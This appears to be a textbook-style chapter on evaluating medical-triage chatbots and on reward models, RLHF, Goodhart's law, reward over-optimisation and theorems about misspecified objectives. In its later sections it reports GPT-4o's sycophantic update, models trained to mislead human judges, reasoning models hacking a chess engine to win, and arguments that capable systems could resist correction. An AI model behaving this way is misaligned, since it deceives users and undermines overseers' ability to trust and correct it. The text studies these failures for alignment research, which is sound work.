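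The researchers' first experiment used 17 scenarios of their own. For an asthma case, they kept the content fixed and ran each model 25 times with lettered answer choices and 25 times with free-text answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for the emergency department but recommended going there in all 25 free-text answers. GPT-5.2 chose that letter 4 times out of 25 and also recommended the emergency department in every free-text answer. Two Claude models from Anthropic were right every time in both formats.

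The second experiment tested six newer models on the original 60 vignettes, without the variations in race, sex and comments. A patient-style rewrite kept all the facts but changed the wording. Two language models converted the free-text answers to the four-level scale.

| Wording | Answer | Within the accepted range, all vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with all the original rules | 81.8% | 17% |
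| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Here free text made the models look worse, the opposite of the asthma result. The researchers had argued in an earlier version of the paper that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but they now say this isn't true in general. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage had told the patient to be seen the same day. Many added conditional advice, such as going to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high, which a four-level scale can't represent.

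The 17% also isn't evidence that newer models have halved the error rate. On the same unvaried vignettes, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one emergency in four, and its overall accuracy was 80.0%, close to the newer models' 81.8%.

The reference standard can also be disputed. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers doubted that the asthma patient needed an emergency department. One reviewer can't overturn the guideline-based judgement of three physicians, but if the doctor is right, most of the original study's missed emergencies weren't errors. Fraile Navarro and colleagues caution that each format produced a new answer, so they can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges scored it.

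Results on newer models still vary. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. Of 50 high-risk responses from each, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash 8 and Grok 4.1 11. Over-triage across all questions was similar, between 5% and 7%, so the better models didn't catch more cases simply by over-triaging more often. With only 50 responses, ChatGPT-5.5's result is compatible with a true under-triage rate from about 3% to 19%.

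### What happens when people use the chatbot

All these vignettes gave the model a complete description. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could supply that description and use the answer. They randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use one of three language models or to join a control group that could use any other source and usually searched the web. Each participant imagined being in one of ten medical situations, chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they suspected. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each situation, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

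When given the full text, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. For people who used the same models, the rates were at most 34.5% and 44.2%. These participants chose the right level of care about as often as the control group but named relevant conditions less often. Participants in every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. A model typically offered about two suggestions, and participants often failed to pick the right one. In one case, two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

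The study ran in autumn 2024 with models that are now old, including GPT-4o, and the participants weren't ill or frightened. Newer models may ask better questions. But a vignette test would not have shown the gap between a model alone and a person using it, and tests in which a language model played the patient didn't show it either. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, and their results predicted those of real people poorly.

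### Advice that leaves something out

A tool can also miss an urgent need by giving sound advice that omits the one step the patient needed. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark to measure this. They created 100 cases, each with 10 variants, from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, altering details to protect patients. They also listed 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test, and three physicians rated how much good or harm each would do. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

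Across 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Doing nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases, so even the worst tool was better than no advice. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a score that counted only harmful recommendations would have missed most of them.

The omission count may be too high. A language model graded the answers and often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it but didn't state it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told. The scoring also favours tools that recommend many actions, because the raters considered only medical harm to the patient and an unnecessary scan that did no harm barely lowered a model's score.

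*IatroBench* (2026) also found more harm from omission than from bad advice in all six models it tested. Average omission scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, where higher is worse, while scores for harmful advice stayed below 0.62. Claude Opus graded the responses and also had the lowest omission score of the six, so a different grader needs to confirm the ranking.

Wu and colleagues then ran a randomised study with 101 doctors, who wrote better plans with a language model than with conventional resources. But they still scored below many models working alone, and they often left out useful steps the model had suggested. Members of the public in Bean's study likewise left information from the tool's answers out of their decisions.

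### Tracing a missed case to its cause

These error rates don't show why a tool missed a case. A fault in the label, the loss, the threshold or the prompt can produce the same wrong answer, and each fault needs a different fix.

The clinic could use its classifier's probability scores to investigate the urgent messages it missed. A message that scored 4.5% fell just short of the 4.8% threshold, so a slightly higher cost ratio would have caught it. If a message scored 0.3%, the clinic should check how staff marked similar messages in the archive. If staff marked most of them as routine, the labels are the likely cause. If the marks are correct but the archive contains only three similar messages, the model had too few examples. If the archive contains hundreds with correct marks, the clinic should suspect the loss or a model that is too simple.

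Outside researchers can rarely do this with a chatbot that returns a letter. Asking the chatbot for its confidence doesn't help much. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their ratings, including all 23 emergencies that they under-triaged, so no threshold on that confidence could have caught those errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health saw too few extreme cases in training, but they had no access to the training data. An outside expert quoted by Medical Brief also complains that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company trained it.

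When Fraile Navarro's team added instructions to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon a doctor must see the patient, GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy on the patient-style messages reached 90.0%, the highest in the study. This was a single run, but the team did not retrain the model, so at least some of the errors depended on the prompt. The improvement in Epic's model is harder to explain because the company changed the type of model, the label and the local tuning at the same time.

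### From vignettes to a clinic's queue

Test sets also contain far more urgent cases than real queues do. *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages* gave ChatGPT 150 invented messages to a kidney clinic, divided equally between non-urgent, urgent and emergency. ChatGPT classified 93% correctly in each of two runs. It rated 1 of the 50 non-urgent messages too urgent in the first run and 4 in the second. These errors have little effect on the test score, but the clinic's 9,800 routine messages would produce 196 false alarms at the first run's rate and 784 at the second's.

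Ramaswamy and colleagues expect real users to get worse results than the vignettes did, because people leave out symptoms. Fraile Navarro and colleagues agree that no patient writes with a vignette's precision, but they point out that a real patient, unlike a vignette, can answer a question or check a blood sugar reading. They recommend testing with conversations in which researchers script the patient's replies.

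A test on real messages avoids these problems, but missed cases are hard to find. Model B leaves 9,240 messages unflagged, of which 40 are urgent. If the clinic picked 500 unflagged messages at random and traced what happened to the patients, it would expect to find about two missed cases, too few to estimate a rate. It would have to trace about 2,300 to find ten. Matching every message to hospital records would be quicker, but it would reveal only cases in which the patient reached a hospital and was diagnosed there.

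## Reward models, and what happens when a proxy is optimised hard

The clinic's classifier only sorts messages that patients have already written, whereas developers train a chatbot to write answers that score well. Nobody can write a formula that scores every possible answer to a patient, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, on human comparisons of answers. Like the clinic's classifier, a reward model predicts the judgments people recorded. But training a chatbot to score higher also pushes it towards any answers the reward model overrates.

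### Fitting a reward model

Suppose the clinic wants a language model to draft replies to patients. The language model writes two replies to the same message, and a rater picks the better one. After thousands of these choices, the developers fit a reward model $r$ that gives each reply a single number. Most use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, in which the probability that a rater prefers reply $a$ to reply $b$ is

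$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two replies score 2 and 1, the formula predicts that raters will pick the first reply 73% of the time. The loss is the log loss from earlier, with the difference in scores as the margin. It is 0.31 if the rater picked the first reply and 1.31 if the rater picked the second. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the formula as the binary logit model that economists use for choices between two options. Only differences in score matter, so adding 10 to every score changes neither the prediction nor the loss.

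Fitting a reward model is therefore empirical risk minimisation again, with pairs of replies in place of messages. If raters tend to pick a soothing reply over a correct one, a well-fitted reward model scores the soothing reply higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the Bradley–Terry formula as a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well.

The developers then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model so that it becomes more likely to write high-scoring replies. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Most developers also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, so training maximises

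$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the new model's distribution over replies $y$, and $\pi_0$ is the original model's. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty on that movement.

### Pooling people who want different things

A reward model gives each reply one score, even when raters disagree because they need different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define hidden context as anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't among the reward model's inputs. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot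 to mention it less. This slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the grant.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the alternatives. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed an equivalent voting rule in the 18th century. Assume that raters compare every pair equally often, that data is unlimited and that the reward model can give any score to any answer. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. Setting the slope of the average loss with respect to $r(a)$ to zero gives

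$$\sum_{b\neq a} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_{b\neq a} p(a,b)$$

The left-hand side is the number of wins the scores predict for answer $a$, and the right-hand side is its actual number of wins. Predicted wins rise with the score, so an answer that wins more of its comparisons gets a higher score.

For example, suppose the clinic's raters compare replies to a question about a mild headache. Of these raters, 80% are at low risk of anything serious, and 20% are at high risk because they take a blood thinner. Each rater picks whichever reply benefits them more.

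| Reply | Benefit at low risk | Benefit at high risk | Average benefit | Comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reassurance | 5 | 1 | 4.2 | 80% | 2.6 |
| Reassurance with warning signs | 4 | 9 | 5.0 | 60% | 1.9 |
| Long leaflet | 1 | 5 | 1.8 | 10% | 0 |

The reply with warning signs has the highest average benefit, but the short reassurance gets the highest score. A comparison records which reply a patient prefers, but not that the warning signs add eight points of benefit for a high-risk patient and subtract only one for a low-risk patient. The scores also fit the comparisons poorly. They predict that 67% of raters prefer the short reply to the one with warning signs, but 80% do.

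The ranking also depends on which other replies the raters compare. Suppose the developers add three versions of the reply with warning signs, each of which every rater finds slightly worse than the original but still better than the leaflet. The original now wins 84% of its comparisons and overtakes the short reassurance, even though 80% of raters still prefer the short reassurance to any other reply. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses this known weakness of the Borda count, which can reject an option that beats every other option head-to-head. In this example, the weakness happens to help the high-risk patients.

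Changing the loss can fix some of these faults. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed that suitable weights in the Bradley–Terry loss can enforce two standard conditions on voting rules. One is Pareto optimality, which requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer ranks higher. But weights can't supply information about how much each answer matters to people, which the comparisons don't record. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also prove that ordinary training gets the ranking right if differences between raters add the same kind of random noise to every answer. The headache replies break that condition because one of them matters far more to one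 group.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average benefit can be lost when different users' comparisons are pooled. They assume that each user chooses between answers according to a personal Bradley–Terry formula, with benefits between 0 and 1 and a parameter $\beta$ for how reliably people pick the answer that is better for them. If each user gives one comparison, then for any method there is a population in which the best achievable average benefit is at least about $\beta/2$ times what the method delivers. At $\beta = 5$, the method delivers at most about 40% of the best achievable average in that population.

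RLHF has a worse guarantee than an alternative that treats training as a game between two sets of answers. When a limit on KL divergence keeps the model near its starting point, the worst-case ratio for RLHF can grow exponentially with $\beta$, even compared with the best model under the same limit. The alternative's ratio stays near $\beta/2$. Real users may disagree in milder ways than these worst cases assume.

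Hidden context also has measurable effects. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public data set in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of the prompts. The rate was 52.4% for a model trained only on helpfulness and 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness. However, the model trained only on harmlessness was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

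Their remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer. Ranking answers by a score near the bottom of the range penalises answers on which raters' standards conflict. For one version, this cut the rate from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 68.2%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic, so it tried to please users even when that was bad for them. OpenAI explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. According to the second, the model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

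OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, changed how memory was used, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

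OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The new model scored well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, which was whether people liked an answer shortly after reading it.

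OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try new models early and give feedback. It also said behavioural problems could block a release even when the metrics looked good. The posts don't include an experiment that removes one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

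### Predicting a score and selecting for it

A rare error matters little when a model is only used to predict, but it can matter a great deal when someone selects the answers with the highest predictions. Suppose the clinic's language model writes $n$ replies to each message and the clinic sends the one with the highest reward. The true benefit of a reply is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward is that benefit plus an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. In a second version, one reply in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model and receives a reward of 10 although its benefit is −5.

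| Replies to choose from | Benefit of the chosen reply, no flaw | Reward of the chosen reply, with the flaw | Benefit of the chosen reply, with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 8.0 | −2.3 |

Without the flaw, selecting harder still increases the benefit, but the reward overstates that benefit by a factor of two because the reply with the highest reward usually gets part of it from an error in its favour. With the flaw, the benefit rises as selection gets harder, levels off and then falls far below that of a random reply, while the reward keeps rising. A test on 500 random replies would probably include no flawed reply, but a search through 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one.

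### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into four variants, which the clinic can illustrate.

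| Variant | Why the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors | The best-scoring reply is usually worse than its score suggests |
| Extremal | A relation that holds for ordinary values breaks down at extreme ones | Longer replies are more helpful until they become too long to read |
| Causal | Changing the proxy doesn't change what it used to indicate | Asking patients for good ratings raises the ratings without improving care |
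| Adversarial | Someone with a different aim exploits the proxy | Patients who want a repeat prescription learn to mention chest pain |

The regressional variant means we should expect a worse result than the proxy predicts, but it rarely makes optimisation harmful. The other three can, and each needs a different remedy. More accurate ratings help with the regressional variant, for example, but won't stop patients from learning which words get a quick reply.

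### Measuring over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how a language model's real quality changes under this pressure. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised language models against the proxies and checked the results against the gold model.

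The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. When the researchers picked the best of $n$ answers, the gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one above). The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is gone at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve with a logarithm in it. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score that reinforcement learning reached at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping early.

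These experiments used models from the GPT-3 era and judged them against a standard that was itself a model, but researchers later found the same pattern in other settings. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that methods that skip the separate reward model also over-optimise, sometimes before completing one pass through the training data. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested human judges the same year in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. After the models were trained, people under time pressure approved of their answers more often, although the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on a reading test and by 18 on a programming test.

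Researchers can also delay the fall by training several reward models and combining their scores. In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues optimised a cautious combination, such as the lowest score. This nearly eliminated over-optimisation when they picked the best of $n$ answers, and with a small KL penalty it also worked for reinforcement learning. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in the same year that combining reward models reduces over-optimisation but doesn't eliminate it, because models trained on the same data often make the same errors.

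### A theorem about what an objective omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that, under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete objective must eventually do harm. They describe the world by $L$ attributes that a person values, such as speed or accuracy. The person's utility $U$ rises with every attribute. Raising any attribute uses up limited resources, so only states $s$ with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible. A machine maximises a proxy that rises with some attributes and ignores the rest.

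Their example is a recommendation system whose designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally. The squares of the four attributes can total at most 100, and the proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality. If the system starts with high diversity and well-being, it could follow this path.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
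|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises utility, because the system is neglecting revenue and engagement. Past the middle row, each further gain in the proxy lowers utility. The last step raises the proxy by about 0.1 and lowers utility by 1.9.

The theorem concerns how far utility can fall. Its main assumption is that, for any level $u$, the possible states with utility of at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing any attribute far enough leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The proof has four steps.

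1. Choose any level of utility $u$, however low. Among the possible states with at least that utility, one has the highest proxy value. Call it $s^*$.
2. Starting from $s^*$, lower an attribute that the proxy ignores. This frees some resources.
3. Spend them on an attribute that the proxy counts. The proxy is now higher than in any state with utility of at least $u$.
4. A machine that keeps raising the proxy towards its maximum will eventually pass the value at $s^*$. From then on, utility is below $u$.

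Step 2 works only if the ignored attribute can fall far enough. The loss in the recommendation example is therefore limited if its attributes can't go below zero. If they could, the sum of squares would make negative values use up resources, contrary to the theorem's assumption. The loss is unlimited if two attributes are constrained only by $e^x + e^y \le 20$, utility is $x+y$, and the proxy is $x$ alone. Utility is highest, at 4.6, when $x = y = 2.3$. Lowering $y$ to −100 lets $x$ rise by only 0.7, but utility drops to −97.

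The proof also requires that the machine never stops, that nobody changes the proxy and that every attribute competes for the same resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how dropping some of these conditions helps. If the machine has to leave the attributes outside the proxy unchanged, raising a suitable proxy also raises utility. People can also improve utility steadily by regularly updating the proxy so that it always includes the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources, provided that the machine changes the world slowly and wastes nothing. In the recommendation system, a unit of resources initially adds seven times as much utility through revenue as through well-being. The two amounts become equal at the best state, where the designer should stop. To follow this rule, the designer must know how much each attribute currently matters, including those that are hard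 to measure.

### How much misspecification is tolerable

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites a criticism of this model by Neth, who points out that a proxy can depend on everything people value and still be too simple. The paper therefore studies proxies that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. Maximising such a proxy leads to a state where no attribute can rise unless another falls. But for any such state, however little people like it, some proxy of this kind leads there. For example, a restaurant's software whose proxy includes both meals served and customer satisfaction could give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

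The researchers also ask how closely a machine's values must match people's before an unlimited optimiser is safe. In a world with finitely many states, none of them perfect, a mismatch on a single state can be enough to make it unsafe. In their example, software controls two railway switches. Its values match people's on three of the four settings, but it gives the highest value to the one that makes two trains collide. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, so the software's values could match people's on about 99.9% of them and still lead to a crash. In a continuous world, allowing any error at all, however small, allows a catastrophic proxy.

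Cross and colleagues acknowledge that these theorems show that a catastrophic proxy exists, not that training is likely to produce one. Their proof for the continuous case adds a narrow spike of high value at the worst possible state, which they don't consider a natural error. More natural errors can also do damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that gives a small reward for reaching an intermediate state on the way to the real goal. In its example, the policy with the highest average reward stays in that state permanently.

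In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much information a designer has to supply to make an objective safe for a highly capable agent. In their model, this is at least $D/p$ bits, where $p$ is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. $D$ is a KL divergence that grows as the value from maximising an arbitrary objective gets closer to zero. For a program that maintains a company's software, they estimate that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes.

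That estimate is probably too pessimistic, even under the model's own assumptions. $D$ reflects the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far less than a full description of it. The bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, if the safety threshold is 0.5, maximising an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01, and $p$ is one in a million. It reaches terabytes only if $p$ is far smaller or safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare among possible outcomes. The main theorem also assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. An extension allows similar outcomes to share a value, which can lower the requirement, although Marklund and colleagues doubt that this would help much in practice.

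### Does optimisation need a limit?

Maier and colleagues draw the strongest conclusion from such results. They argue that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation, because developers can't write down everything they want, and training wouldn't reproduce it exactly even if they could. They expect that without a limit, increasingly capable systems will pursue the wrong goals and resist correction until people irreversibly lose control of them.

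Maier and colleagues base their argument on mathematical work by El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, Lê-Nguyên Hoang and Adrien Majka about the difference between the proxy and the true goal. The effect of optimising the proxy depends on how often this difference takes extreme values. Optimisation remains useful if extreme differences are rarer than extreme values of the goal, but if they are common enough, further optimisation lowers the goal, in some cases without limit. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose systems, because errors can grow in any respect that the proxy does not constrain. They add that nobody can find the point where optimisation becomes harmful in advance, since that would require a formula for the true goal.

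The mathematics covers particular families of distributions and doesn't establish which case applies to real systems, though measurements can provide some evidence. In 2024, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are too common. They then measured the scores of several open reward models and found them consistent with light tails. This is evidence against heavy-tailed errors in those models but doesn't rule them out in others.

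Real training also stops long before the proxy reaches its maximum. The language model that maximises reward minus the KL penalty gives each reply $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. In the earlier example with the flawed reward, a weight of 4 produces 1.1% flawed replies, an average reward of 0.6 and an average benefit of 0.19. A weight of 1 produces 89% flawed replies, an average reward of 9.1 and an average benefit of −4.3. A suitable penalty thus makes a flawed reward model useful, but a developer who looked only at the reward would choose the harmful weight. Finding the right weight requires a separate check on the true benefit.

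Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this, called Goldilocks' Law. The theorem guarantees only that at least one combination of proxy and level of optimisation beats not optimising at all, however little information a designer can supply, provided that some uninformed policies turn out better than others. Marklund and colleagues list penalties for moving away from the original model and early stopping as the usual ways to limit optimisation, and note that both also limit how useful a system can become. Maier and colleagues also recommend early stopping, along with limits on model size. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether developers can set these limits by trial and error.

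Trial and error works if people notice the harm and can undo it. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update within days, but only after its tests had missed the problem and the public had used the model. An update would be harder to reverse in a system that acts in the world or hides its errors. Maier and colleagues cite a study in which reasoning models, told to beat a chess engine, often exploited flaws in the software to register a win. The researchers could recognise that failure easily because chess has clear rules, but a subtle error in medical advice may take months to appear in patients' records.

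### Proxies that hold up under pressure

Some proxies remain reliable under hard optimisation because they coincide with the goal. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give the example of proving a precisely stated theorem. If a sound program checks the proof, a proof that passes is what people wanted, however hard the model searched for it. For tasks without such a check, they propose replacing the single proxy with many separate requirements. Each requirement has its own loss, set of cases and threshold for an acceptable loss, and training aims to violate as few requirements as possible.

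The thresholds remove much of the incentive to over-optimise. Once a self-driving car imitates human drivers well enough, it gains nothing from imitating them better, so progress on ordinary roads can't make up for hitting an obstacle. The clinic could set separate requirements for its reply-writing model, such as telling at least 99% of patients with stroke symptoms to call an ambulance and keeping most replies under 150 words. Once the replies were short enough, the model would get no credit for leaving out a warning to shorten them further.

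The clinic could also hold back some requirements during training and use them as a test, just as it holds back messages to detect overfitting. The test would estimate the gap between new and training requirements, which is the average squared violation over all requirements of the kind being sampled minus the average over the training requirements. Each average lies between 0 and 1, so the gap can range from −1 to 1. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate that their simplest method needs 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 examples to estimate the gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. A more elaborate method needs fewer examples when the required accuracy is high.

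Few clinics could write thousands of independent requirements, and the guarantee covers only the kinds of requirement someone thought to include. If nobody at OpenAI had thought of sycophancy, a test on held-back requirements could have missed it too.
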